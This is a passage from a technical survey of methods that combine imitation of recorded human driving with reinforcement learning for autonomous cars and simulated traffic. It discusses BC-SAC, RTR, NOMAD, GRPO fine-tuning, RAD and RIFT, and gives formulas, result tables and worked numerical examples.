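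Driving side is a small part of the transfer problem. Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that its traffic kept right, then tested the Boston clone on it without further training. The clone's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%, far below the 55.8% it achieved in Boston. The Singapore clone gained 1.5 points when they mirrored Boston. NOMAD also helped about as much in the transfer from Boston to Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps right.

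Road shape probably matters more. In one of the paper's examples, the Boston clone drifts off a narrow Singapore street within 2.4 seconds. The failure figures fit this explanation, since leaving the road was the most common problem and collisions were comparatively rare.

### What the anchor and local data contribute

Cars trained by self-play in Singapore without an anchor almost always arrived but drove less like people. Wang and colleagues conclude that human driving data helps keep the cars realistic. But their comparison removes both the cloned starting point and the KL penalty, so it can't show how much each contributes.

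Even with the penalty, the speeds and acceleration of NOMAD's cars became less human-like than those of the Boston clone they started from. During training, the speed and acceleration part of the realism score fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The overall score still improved because the cars learned to stay on Singapore's roads, which raised the map part from about 0.55 to 0.87.

To test whether the local map matters, the researchers continued training the Boston clone by self-play in recorded Boston scenes. It then did better in Singapore than the original clone, but fell well short of NOMAD. This supports practising on the local map, although the two policies differed in other ways, such as the number of training scenes (3,200 for the Boston version and 25,600 for NOMAD). All the Singapore recordings come from one district, so NOMAD had practised on the same streets it was tested on. A company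 with a map of its new city would have that advantage too, but the result doesn't show how NOMAD would drive in parts of Singapore missing from its map.

Adding local demonstrations made surprisingly little difference. The researchers cloned a policy from 3,200 Singapore scenes and continued training it by self-play in both recorded and generated scenes. It did only modestly better than NOMAD, so using an anchor from the wrong city seems to hurt performance only slightly on these measures. But the measures may miss things local drivers would notice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the realism score doesn't directly assess signalling, horn use or courtesy gestures, and that a map can't fully capture local driving culture.

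The researchers also checked whether separate training runs had developed incompatible conventions. They trained NOMAD five times and mixed cars from different runs in the same scenes. The success rate barely changed. At one point in training, for example, it was 88.5% whether the cars came from the same run or from different runs. The researchers credit the shared anchor, but all five runs also used the same lanes and the same way of choosing goals, which could have produced the same agreement. Repeating the test with cars trained without an anchor would separate the two explanations.

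When recorded traffic replaced the other NOMAD cars, fewer cars reached their goals, although their realism score rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that merging and giving way had come to depend on other cars cooperating, which replayed cars don't do. Real drivers would cooperate to some extent, but NOMAD has not yet been tested in traffic that reacts as they do.

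## Imitation and reward trained at the same time

Concurrent imitation trains one network in a single run on both an imitation loss from recorded driving and a reward in simulation, without a frozen anchor. In 2022, Lu and colleagues applied this approach to a large collection of real driving data, using a method called BC-SAC.

### Where the human data counts

The objective that Lu and colleagues maximise has two parts:

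J = E_π [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] + λ E_D [ ln π(a | o) ]

The first part is the expected return, averaged over the situations the policy π gets into when it drives. The second is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the drivers' actions in the recordings D, which is the behavioural cloning loss with its sign reversed.

The second part maximises the average log-probability of real drivers' actions. This is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from human driving to the policy, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. HR-PPO and spiced self-play minimise the same kind of divergence, but from an anchor's predictions instead of real choices, which amounts to cloning the anchor. Real choices are more trustworthy, but a recording contains only one driver's action at each moment, so the network still has to generalise across similar moments to estimate how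 often people take each action.

The bigger difference is that Cornelisse and colleagues average the divergence over observations from the policy's own driving, while Lu and colleagues average it over recorded observations. In a situation that no recording contains, Lu and colleagues' cloning term is zero whatever the policy does, so only the reward shapes its behavior there.

In between, the balance depends on how common a situation is in each set of data. Treating situations separately, the effective weight of imitation is

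λ × (how often the recordings contain the situation) / (how often the policy meets it)

Suppose 90% of recorded drivers wait at a certain kind of gap, going earns 0.5 more reward than waiting, and λ is 0.5. If the policy meets such gaps as often as the recorded drivers did, the best policy waits 68% of the time. If it meets them ten times as often, it waits only 9% of the time, and if the recordings contain no such gap, it never waits. The best policy would wait 68% of the time in all three cases if the penalty were measured on the policy's own driving and the anchor correctly predicted 90% waiting.

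Lu and colleagues want this shift, arguing that demonstrations should guide the car where they are plentiful and reward should take over where they are scarce. This makes sense for emergencies, because few drivers have been in one and a collision is easy to define. It works less well when a car has drifted somewhere harmless but unusual, such as halfway between two empty lanes, because a safety reward doesn't train it to return to its lane as a person would.

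In practice the switch is less abrupt, because one network chooses the actions in every situation, so cloning in recorded situations also affects what the car does in similar unrecorded ones. But reward training can overwrite this imitated behavior where there are no recordings to maintain it. A frozen anchor's predictions stay the same throughout training.

### How BC-SAC works

BC-SAC adds cloning to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can reuse stored driving data from earlier versions of the policy. SAC alternates between training a critic and training the policy, which is called the actor. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return if the car takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

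1. The critic learns to match a target made up of the reward just received and its own estimate for the next step: r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − ln π(a′ | s′) ]. Here s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the policy chooses there.
2. The actor learns to maximise E [ Q(s, a) + H(π) ] + λ E_D [ ln π(a | s) ]. The entropy H(π) encourages the car to try varied actions, and the last term is the cloning term.

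The cloning term enters only the actor's update, so the critic's estimates don't reflect how human-like the driving is. As with HR-PPO, the car therefore has no incentive to avoid situations where human-like driving will be difficult. Lu and colleagues apply the two parts in separate steps, with one cloning update at half the learning rate for every eight reward updates. The balance between imitation and reward depends on this schedule as well as on λ.

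The reward covers only safety and has two parts, which the simulator adds together:

collision reward = min(d − 1, 0)

off-road reward = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

In the first formula, d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. In the second, e is how far the car is past the road edge, and is negative while the car is on the road. A car half a metre from a parked van receives −0.5 at every step, and a car right at the road edge receives −1. A car with at least a metre of clearance on all sides receives zero, the maximum.

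A car could earn that maximum by parking. The discount factor of 0.92 also gives little weight to later outcomes. If the policy acts 15 times a second, which is the sampling rate of the recordings, an outcome two seconds ahead counts for only 0.92³⁰, or about 8%, of its full value. So the policy has to learn forward progress, lane discipline and most of its planning from the imitation term.

### Training and testing on difficult driving

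Waymo's vehicles recorded the data over more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues cut it into ten-second segments and used 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. Because most driving is uneventful, they also built sets of difficult segments. A classifier trained on about 86,000 human-labelled examples predicted whether a Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss if it drove through a segment in simulation. They ranked a separate set of four million segments by this prediction and took the most difficult 1%, 10% and 50%.

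The baselines for BC-SAC were plain behavioural cloning, SAC without human data, and MGAIL, a closed-loop imitation method. MGAIL trains a classifier to tell simulated driving from recorded driving, and trains the policy to produce driving that the classifier labels as recorded. Like reinforcement learning, it trains the policy on the results of its own actions, so closed-loop training alone cannot explain any advantage BC-SAC has over MGAIL.

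In the tests, other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table shows the share of segments in which the car collided or left the road at least once. All four policies trained on the most difficult 10% of segments, which gave the best results overall. Route progress is the distance the car covered in the unselected segments, as a share of the recorded driver's distance.

| | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unselected | Route progress |
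|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

The headline figures come from the first column, where BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL (the better of the two imitation methods), 40% less often than SAC, and 55% less often than plain cloning.

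This advantage appears only in difficult driving. In the unselected segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and drove further, though the difference in failures is no larger than the variation between training runs. Most recordings are of ordinary driving, so it makes sense that adding a reward helps least there.

BC-SAC also travels less distance than the imitation methods, so it has fewer chances to crash. If the cars fell behind by the same proportions in the hardest segments, BC-SAC would have about a third fewer failures than MGAIL over the same distance, and about half as many as SAC. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

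The choice of training segments affects cloning more than it affects BC-SAC. When Lu and colleagues trained on all 6.4 million segments, cloning failed in 9.74% of the hardest tests, compared with 5.79% after training on 400,000 difficult segments. The extra segments mostly showed easy driving and seem to have outweighed the difficult examples. BC-SAC failed in 3.72% and 2.59% of the tests, respectively. It also learns from a reward, which penalises a near miss whether or not similar ones are common in the recordings.

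### Cars that swerve and cars that stop

The SAC car chose very strong steering and acceleration more often than recorded drivers did. It swerved and changed speed abruptly. With the cloning term, the distribution of actions was close to that in the recordings.

The reward did not discourage the swerving, because a car can steer sharply from side to side without penalty as long as it stays a metre away from other vehicles and the road edge. SAC's entropy term may have made the swerving worse, since it rewards varied actions.

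SAC cars were also slow. In one example, the SAC car slows down in the middle of a junction and a replayed vehicle hits it from behind, while the BC-SAC car keeps a normal speed and gets through. Reward-trained cars in self-play, which earned a reward for reaching a goal, rushed instead. Both kinds of car exploit gaps in their reward, and imitation helps in both cases because human drivers don't rush or stop for no reason.

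Lu and colleagues then sorted 80 failures from difficult segments by cause, 40 for BC-SAC and 40 for MGAIL.

| Cause | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something at the side | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong lane or bad merge | 7 | 0 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Hit by a replayed vehicle after straying from the recorded path | 15 | 6 |

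MGAIL's most common failure was a small side collision during otherwise realistic driving. Imitation is bad at correcting this sort of mistake because a path that passes 10 centimetres from a car door looks almost the same as one that touches it, while a collision reward clearly distinguishes the two.

BC-SAC's most common failure is partly due to the test, since a real driver might have braked. But its seven lane failures, compared with none for MGAIL, suggest that the car did not fully learn from the cloning term to keep to the correct lane as humans do. The reward has no term for lanes, so the car had to learn this mostly from the cloning term.

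*V-Max* (2025), an open framework for reinforcement-learned driving, includes a reimplementation of BC-SAC. BC-SAC complied with the lane's direction in 97.90% of its driving, almost exactly matching the recorded drivers' 97.91%, while SAC alone complied in 98.75%. So imitation brought the car closer to human driving on this measure by making it slightly less compliant. A developer who wants a car to obey a rule better than humans do needs to put that rule in the reward.

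### RTR: imitation under a constraint

In BC-SAC, the human data doesn't directly affect what the car does after it leaves recorded situations. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing whole simulated journeys with recorded ones. Its method, Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR), from the self-driving company Waabi, simulates traffic using one network to control all the vehicles in a scene.

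Let τ be a trajectory, meaning everything the vehicles do in a scene. P_π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces it, and P_E(τ) is the probability that human drivers do. The aim is to

minimise KL(P_π, P_E), subject to E_π [ R(τ) ] ≥ 0

where R falls by 1 for each collision or departure from the road and is otherwise zero. R can never be positive, so the constraint allows no infractions at all. This is reverse KL, so it penalises the policy for producing journeys that people would rarely make.

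The usual way to handle a constraint is to build it into the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = KL(P_π, P_E) − λ E_π [ R(τ) ]

= E_π [ ln P_π(τ) − ln P_E(τ) − λ R(τ) ]

= E_π [ − ln P_E(τ) − λ R(τ) ] − H(π)

The last step uses the fact that the average of ln P_π(τ) is minus the policy's entropy, leaving out the starting position, which the policy doesn't control. The policy should therefore produce journeys that are likely for people, contain no infractions and remain varied. (One line of the published derivation has a plus sign before the reward term, but the next line has the correct minus.)

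Enforcing the constraint exactly would require raising λ throughout training for as long as any infractions remained. Zhang and colleagues instead keep λ fixed, at 5 in their main experiments. This turns the constraint into an ordinary penalty, so the policy can still commit a few infractions if doing so makes its driving more human-like.

The formula also requires P_E(τ), which nobody knows. Recordings show journeys that people made, but they don't give the probability that a person would have made some other journey. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the probability falls exponentially with distance from the recorded journey:

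P_E(τ) ∝ exp [ − D(τ_E, τ) ]

Here τ_E is the recording and D adds up the differences between simulated and recorded states, such as positions, at each step. Taking logarithms turns − ln P_E(τ) into D plus a constant, so the imitation part of training reduces D. This requires only recorded states, with no need to infer steering and pedal movements. Because the simulator moves vehicles by a simple differentiable formula, training can calculate directly how a small change in steering now would affect D several seconds later.

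A car that drifts off the recorded path now has a human example to return to. But measuring the distance to that path treats one driver's choice as the only human one. If half of drivers stay in their lane and half move to the next, a path along the line between the lanes is, on average, no further from the recordings than a path in either lane. The entropy term might have helped preserve variety, but Zhang and colleagues left it out after finding that their method worked without it.

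### Highway traffic and staged emergencies

RTR trains on two kinds of scene. The first comes from recorded highway driving, with 465 twenty-second clips for training and 115 for testing. The second comes from 25 types of dangerous event designed by safety engineers, such as a sudden cut-in or hard braking by a scripted vehicle. A program varied the details to produce 333 scenes, half for training and half for testing. Because no human drove these scenes, RTR learns from them using only the reward.

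The table compares RTR with the alternatives that Zhang and colleagues trained using the same network. Position error is the distance between a simulated vehicle and the recorded one after five seconds.

| | Collided, recorded scenes | Left road, recorded scenes | Position error | Collided, staged scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 22.1% | 58.7% | 4.5 m | 17.0% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5.0 m | 12.1% |
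| Reward only | 0.2% | 0.2% | 56.9 m | 4.3% |
| Cloning + reward | 3.1% | 1.9% | 47.3 m | 4.5% |
| RTR | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5.2 m | 3.6% |

RTR is about as safe as training on reward alone and stays almost as close to the recordings as closed-loop imitation does. The cars trained on reward alone stayed safe by slowing down. Nearly all of their 57-metre error was along the road. A car that brakes steadily at 4.6 metres per second squared falls that far behind in five seconds. Adding a reward for driving at the speed limit reduced the error only to 21 metres.

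The "cloning + reward" method follows BC-SAC, and its 47-metre error is the clearest sign of what happens when imitation covers only recorded situations. Zhang and colleagues explain that outside those situations, only the reward guides the cars, and it favours braking. But this comparison puts BC-SAC at a greater disadvantage than Waymo's own tests did. With cloning alone, more than half the vehicles left the road here, probably in part because the method had only 465 clips to learn from. Waymo's BC-SAC car, trained on 400,000 segments, covered 88% of the recorded distance, so a large dataset seems to reduce the problem considerably.

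Most of RTR's improvement in emergencies came from training on staged ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained RTR on the recorded scenes alone, 9.6% of vehicles collided in the staged scenes, compared with 12.1% for closed-loop imitation. Adding staged scenes to the training lowered the rate to 3.6%. The benefit extended to new types of event. In 84 scenes built from 11 event types absent from training, RTR vehicles collided in 5.0% of cases, and vehicles trained by closed-loop imitation collided in 11.8%.

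Zhang and colleagues also tested realism indirectly. With each method, they simulated 589 scenes, trained a separate model on those scenes to predict where vehicles would go next, and tested that model on real traffic. The average error was 1.58 metres with data from RTR, 1.75 from closed-loop imitation and 9.06 from cloning plus reward. This evidence is useful because the test doesn't measure how closely RTR reproduces particular recordings.

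They also tried replacing the distance to recorded driving with a KL penalty towards a frozen imitation policy, similar to the anchored methods. Position error rose from 5 metres to 26 when they added the penalty to the loss, and to 15 when they subtracted it from the reward. They conclude that an imperfect anchor guides training less well than a distance to real driving. That may be true for a highway model fitted to 465 clips, but RTR is trained directly to reduce distance from a recording, which gives it an advantage on position error. Collision rates in staged scenes ranged from 3.6% to 5.1% across the three versions, with differences within the margin of error.

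A distance to a recording can be computed only for scenes that were recorded, so unlike an anchor, it can't guide a car through a staged emergency or the randomly generated scenes that NOMAD uses.

### When the human saw more than the car

These methods assume that a car should do what a person did in the same situation. That assumption can fail if the person was responding to something the car can't detect, such as a horn, a pedestrian's glance or the road beyond its sensors' range. Researchers call this problem the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) defines it as arising whenever the demonstrator and the learner observe the world differently. The gap causes harm when the demonstrator's behaviour isn't the best choice given what the learner can observe.

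A car trained on recordings made in clear weather may have to drive in fog. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it can see only 20 metres ahead, it should go no faster than about 15 metres per second. But the recorded drivers could see much further and drove at 20 metres per second, so a car that copies them perfectly will drive too fast. More recordings from clear weather won't help, because none of them shows a driver slowing down because of poor visibility.

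Grislain and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a maze. An expert that could always see the goal walked straight to it. The learner could see only its immediate surroundings, so it needed to explore, but the demonstrations contained no exploration. Cloning worked well when the expert and learner had the same view and failed when the expert saw more. A learner trained by reinforcement learning with the same restricted view learned to explore and find the goal, so the task was possible with that view.

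They then restricted the view of simulated cars in Waymo scenes. They trained one set of policies by cloning and another by adding a small PPO loss to the cloning loss, with a reward of −1 for each step in which the car overlapped another vehicle and −1 for each step off the road. Each training scene ran twice, once along the recorded path to calculate the cloning loss and once with the policy driving to collect the reward. The table shows the share of 44,097 test scenes in which the car collided or left the road while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

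| What the car could observe | Collided, cloning | Collided, cloning + reward | Left road, cloning | Left road, cloning + reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Own position, with errors of about 3 m | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Each vehicle hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Within 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Within 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
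| A 120-degree cone of 4 m | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The reward reduced departures from the road in every case, and most for the car whose view extended only four metres in every direction. Grislain and colleagues also describe policies that learned to brake hard when a road line or another vehicle came into view. Recorded drivers saw these things earlier and slowed down smoothly, so the hard braking is less human-like, but it is sensible for a car with such a short view.

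However, the driving results are weak evidence that the imitation gap was the main problem. Reducing the car's view from the whole scene to four metres raised the cloned policy's collision rate by only two percentage points, so the policy apparently made little use of distant vehicles. The reward also helped about as much when the car could observe the whole scene. Grislain and colleagues suggest that a gap exists even then, because human drivers also hear traffic, but compounding errors would produce the same result. Even with the small reward term, the cars still collided in more than a fifth of the scenes.

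The maze is the more important example for choosing λ. If the person knew something that the car doesn't, a larger imitation weight can make the car less safe, however good the recordings are. A frozen anchor trained on the same drivers has the same problem. Developers can sometimes avoid it by changing the demonstrator. *LEAD* (2025) uses a computer program as the demonstrator and restricts its inputs so that it relies less on things the learning car can't observe, which isn't possible with recordings of people.

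### What later methods kept and changed

*DriveMLP* (2026) is the most direct later test of BC-SAC's approach. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, working mainly at Mercedes-Benz, trained the same small network in several ways and scored it on nuPlan, where the best possible score is 100.

| Training method | Replayed traffic | Rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Cloning + reward, following BC-SAC | 77.2 | 78.1 |
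| Reward for staying close to the recording | 90.4 | 86.5 |

Combining cloning with a reward was far better than cloning alone, which supports the basic idea. But the best method dropped the cloning loss and turned imitation into the reward itself. Like RTR, it compares the car with the recorded driver throughout the car's own simulated journey. At each step, the car earns

r = 0.7 exp [ − δ / (3κ) ] + 0.3 exp [ − Δv / 4 ]

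where δ is its distance from the recorded position, κ is how far the recorded driver moved in that step, and Δv is the difference in speed in metres a second. Dividing by κ allows larger errors at higher speeds. A collision, leaving the road or straying too far from the recorded speed ends the episode with a penalty of −1.

The exponential discourages a path between two lanes. Suppose two lanes are 3.5 metres apart, half of drivers take each, and κ is one metre. A car midway between the lanes is always 1.75 metres from the recorded driver, so the position part of its reward, before weighting, is exp(−0.58), or 0.56. A car that picks one lane earns 1 when the recorded driver took that lane and 0.31 when the driver took the other, for an average of 0.66. Picking a lane therefore earns more, whereas with a plain distance the two would be equal. When Canevaro and colleagues used the raw distance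 without dividing by κ, the score in rule-based traffic fell from 86.5 to 47.6, although this changed the scaling of the reward as well as its shape.

Their car also recovered well from errors. When they added strong random noise to its steering and acceleration, it still scored above 82 in rule-based traffic. A larger planner trained by imitation, including on artificially disturbed positions, dropped to nearly 40.

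The gap between the second and third rows of the table probably overstates the weakness of concurrent cloning. Other planners trained only on recordings score between 77 and 83 in rule-based traffic, so the cloning in this comparison was unusually poor, which would also lower the score of a method that includes it. The result shows that following a recorded driver is an effective way to learn competent driving. But nuPlan scores safety, progress and comfort rather than similarity to people, so the result doesn't show which method is easiest for other drivers to anticipate.

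The distance reward also ties training to replayed traffic. Canevaro and colleagues note that if other cars reacted to the policy, the recorded path might no longer be the right response to them. In self-play every car's behaviour changes, so a developer who wants other cars to react during training needs either an anchor or a cloning loss restricted to recorded situations.

The planner in *ReCogDrive* (2025) first learns by imitation and then from a simulator's scores, with a cloning loss to keep it from collapsing while it explores. The examples for that loss come from a reference policy instead of directly from recordings, which makes the approach more like an anchored method.

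Imitation also helps stabilize offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed collection of driving data and can't try out its own actions. The critic may greatly overestimate the value of an action missing from the data, and without a simulator nothing corrects the mistake. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025), removing the cloning term made training unstable. The resulting policy had a collision rate of 87.3% and completed 21.6% of its routes on average, compared with 46.5% for the version with cloning. The cloning term in that work mainly serves to produce a usable policy, and making the driving human-like is secondary.

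Some later methods also stop using one set of weights for both objectives. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIRL-AD*, train an imitation actor and a reward actor side by side, keeping a small cloning term in the reward actor's loss. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) describes a planner with a separate branch for each objective. Both respond to the concern that imitation and reward can conflict when they train a shared network.

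## Fine-tuning pretrained driving models, and keeping the two objectives apart

BC-SAC optimises imitation and reward together in one network from the start of training. Many later systems instead train a large model on recorded driving first, then use reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes. This approach became popular with language models. It suits driving because recordings are plentiful, and a model that can already drive doesn't have to learn steering by trial and error.

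The reward can still move the tuned model away from human driving. Developers limit this change with a KL penalty, a reward for staying close to the recording, or an imitation loss that continues through the second stage. They can also freeze part of the network or stop after relatively few updates.

### Waymo's traffic agents

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, applied the recipe to simulated traffic at Waymo. They first cloned a model from 486,000 Waymo scenes. At each step it chooses an acceleration for every road user from a 13-by-13 grid, taking everyone's earlier movements into account. Then they let the model drive all the road users itself and gave each one the reward

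r = −‖p − q‖ − λ × (1 if it is colliding, otherwise 0)

where p is its simulated position and q its recorded position at the same moment. The learning method was REINFORCE, which raises or lowers the probability of each action according to how well the rest of the run went. It has no KL penalty and no frozen reference, so the distance term does the work of keeping the traffic human-like. The second stage was also as long as the first, at a million updates, though with a very low learning rate.

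The table shows results for models with 1 million and 10 million parameters. Recorded driving gets 0.722 on this version of the Waymo realism score.

| | Realism | Collision score | Off-road score | ADE | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M, cloning only | 0.490 | 0.544 | 0.525 | 6.3 m | 3.2 m |
| 1M, reward only | 0.320 | 0.239 | 0.164 | 7.8 m | 6.9 m |
| 1M, cloning then reward | 0.597 | 0.863 | 0.804 | 2.4 m | 1.9 m |
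| 10M, cloning only | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 4.5 m | 2.3 m |
| 10M, cloning then reward | 0.608 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 2.4 m | 1.7 m |

The small tuned model beats an untuned model ten times its size. Most of the safety gain came from tuning in closed loop rather than from the collision penalty. With the penalty's weight, λ, set to zero, tuning raised the small model's collision score from 0.544 to 0.834, and the best setting, λ = 2, added only another 0.029. The cloned model tended to drift off the recorded path, and closed-loop training corrected this. Raising λ to 10 gave worse results, with a collision score of 0.831 and an ADE of 3.1 metres.

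Tuning may have made the model's runs less varied. Before tuning, the larger model's average run was twice as far from the recording as the closest of 32 runs. Afterwards, it was 1.4 times as far. Part of that change is an improvement, because fewer runs drift away from the recording. But, as in RTR, rewarding closeness to a single recorded path also favours runs that are more alike. The score for turning speed also fell, from 0.502 to 0.455.

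Peng and colleagues also tested whether the tuned traffic is better for evaluating planners. They ranked 64 simple planners in several kinds of traffic and compared each ranking with the one from replayed traffic. Tuning raised the larger model's rank correlation with replay from 0.845 to 0.866. This is weak evidence of better traffic, since a model rewarded for staying near the recordings should agree more with replay. *SPACeR*, by contrast, presents low agreement with replay as an advantage of its traffic.

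### Comparing several plans for the same scene

Many of the newer planners use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how well things should go from each situation, and judges actions against that estimate. GRPO needs no such network. It samples a group of G plans for the same scene, scores them all and judges each against the others:

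Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then maximises

J = (1/G) Σ min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − β KL(π, ref)

where ρᵢ is the ratio of the plan's new probability to its old one. The clipping is the same as in PPO, and the last term is the reverse-KL penalty.

Suppose four plans score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the last because it ends in a crash. Their advantages are 0.66, 0.66, 0.40 and −1.72, so training mostly discourages the crash. If all four plans are good and score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A difference of 0.03 between two safe plans then has about as much effect as the difference between a safe plan and a crash did in the first example.

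A modest KL penalty makes driving more human-like mainly when it decides between plans with nearly equal rewards. GRPO leaves few such near-ties because it divides reward differences by the group's own standard deviation, which can make small differences large. If a slightly pushier plan scores 0.01 more for progress, GRPO can push hard towards it, even though either plan would have been fine. A developer who wants the policy to choose the more human-like plan in such cases needs a larger β or a reward that ignores small differences.

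GRPO also needs a quick way to score complete plans, which the NAVSIM benchmark provides. NAVSIM checks a plan against recorded traffic that doesn't react, and combines the results as follows:

score = no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

A plan that causes a collision therefore scores zero, however smooth it is. The formula has no term for similarity to human driving, so any similarity has to come from the pretrained model and whatever keeps the fine-tuned model close to it.

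### Four ways of holding a planner near its start

Four systems from 2025 use four different restraints:

- Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, tune a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that takes camera images and outputs short movements from a vocabulary of 2,048. They use GRPO with the KL penalty towards a reference policy.
- *ReCogDrive* tunes a diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a path in a series of steps. It has no explicit KL term, but keeps a cloning loss on paths sampled from its reference policy.
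- Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, alternate PPO updates with imitation updates on human recordings. They also penalise the car for straying too far from the recorded path.
- Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RIFT*, freeze the part of the network that generates possible paths and tune only the part that chooses among them. They deliberately remove the KL penalty.

The cloning loss in *ReCogDrive* amounts to a forward-KL penalty, whereas AutoVLA's penalty is reverse KL. ReCogDrive's diffusion planner scored 86.8 on NAVSIM before reward training. With a cloning weight of 0.001, its score fell to 85.9, which the researchers describe as a training collapse. The score rose to 89.6 with a weight of 0.01 and to 88.6 with 0.1. Reward training lasted only 10 passes through the data, after 200 of imitation, which also limits how far the planner can move from its imitation-trained behavior.

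At the best weight, the score for staying on the road rose from 95.1 to 97.8 and the progress score from 81.1 to 83.5, while the collision score barely changed, from 98.3 to 98.2. The training reward was the benchmark's own score, so some improvement was to be expected. The improvement doesn't show whether the car became easier or harder for other drivers to anticipate.

### Mixing reward and imitation steps

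RAD shows most clearly how the balance between reward and imitation matters. Gao and colleagues trained a camera-based planner on 2,000 hours of human driving, then rebuilt 4,305 risky, crowded scenes as photorealistic 3D environments, using 3,968 for reinforcement learning and 337 for testing. In both sets, the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The table shows the results of changing the ratio of reward steps to imitation steps in the final training stage.

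| Reward steps : imitation steps | Collided | Average distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 22.9% | 0.24 m |
| 1 : 0 | 14.3% | 0.35 m |
| 2 : 1 | 13.7% | 0.27 m |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9% | 0.26 m |
| 8 : 1 | 12.5% | 0.32 m |

At a ratio of four to one, the car collided less often than with either objective alone and stayed nearly as close to the human path as with pure imitation. The exact ratio is less certain than it looks in the table, because 8.9% and 12.5% of 337 scenes are about 30 and 42 collisions, and that gap could be partly luck.

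The policy in the reward-only row also relied on human data, since it started from imitation and its reward penalised straying from the recorded path. These penalties also reduce collisions. When Gao and colleagues removed the position penalty, the collision rate at the best ratio rose from 8.9% to 15.1%. As in other replay tests, staying near the recorded path may help less in traffic that reacts.

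### Freezing the paths instead of penalising divergence

RIFT is meant for simulated traffic, where a developer may want some drivers to be more aggressive than average. Chen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty hinders this by pulling the traffic back towards the average. They start from Pluto, a planner trained on recorded driving from nuPlan, and tune it in CARLA to control the cars most likely to cross the tested car's route. Pluto generates candidate paths and scores each one. Tuning changes only the scoring, so the tuned car can't produce a new kind of path, but it can start choosing one that people rarely take.

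Removing the penalty made training less stable. The method updates every candidate path, including those the car didn't drive, so a path's probability can rise greatly even if the path is bad. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.30 and the advantage is −1, the objective contains a term of −30, which can outweigh the other terms. Chen and colleagues limit such terms to a fixed multiple of the advantage, a technique called dual clipping.

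Cars trained with dual clipping covered about 12% more of their routes than cars trained using GRPO with the KL penalty, and had a similar collision rate. Replacing dual clipping with ordinary PPO clipping reduced progress by a third, but also reduced collisions from 6.8 to 2.0 per kilometre.

The evidence that this traffic stayed realistic is weaker. Chen and colleagues measure realism by whether speeds and accelerations follow a bell curve and by how close speeds are to a target speed set in CARLA. Neither measure compares the cars with human drivers. Tuning the whole output stage instead of only the scoring lowered progress but changed the realism measures only slightly, so there is little direct evidence that freezing the paths preserved human habits.

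### When two losses pull on the same weights

Zheng and colleagues use separate actors, and *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* uses separate branches. Both give the reason that imitation and reward produce conflicting gradients in a shared network. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights improves an objective fastest. Two gradients conflict if following one makes the other's objective worse.

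Take a network with just two weights. Suppose the gradient for imitation is (3, 1) and the gradient for reward is (−2, 2). For a small step, the change in an objective is roughly the step size times the sum of the products of matching numbers. With a step size of 0.01:

| Training follows | Change in imitation | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reward only | −0.04 | +0.08 |
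| Both | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Both, with reward counted three times | −0.02 | +0.20 |

Training on both objectives improves both, but more slowly than training on each alone. This stops working when one gradient is much larger than the other, as in the last row, where the car gets worse at imitation on every step.

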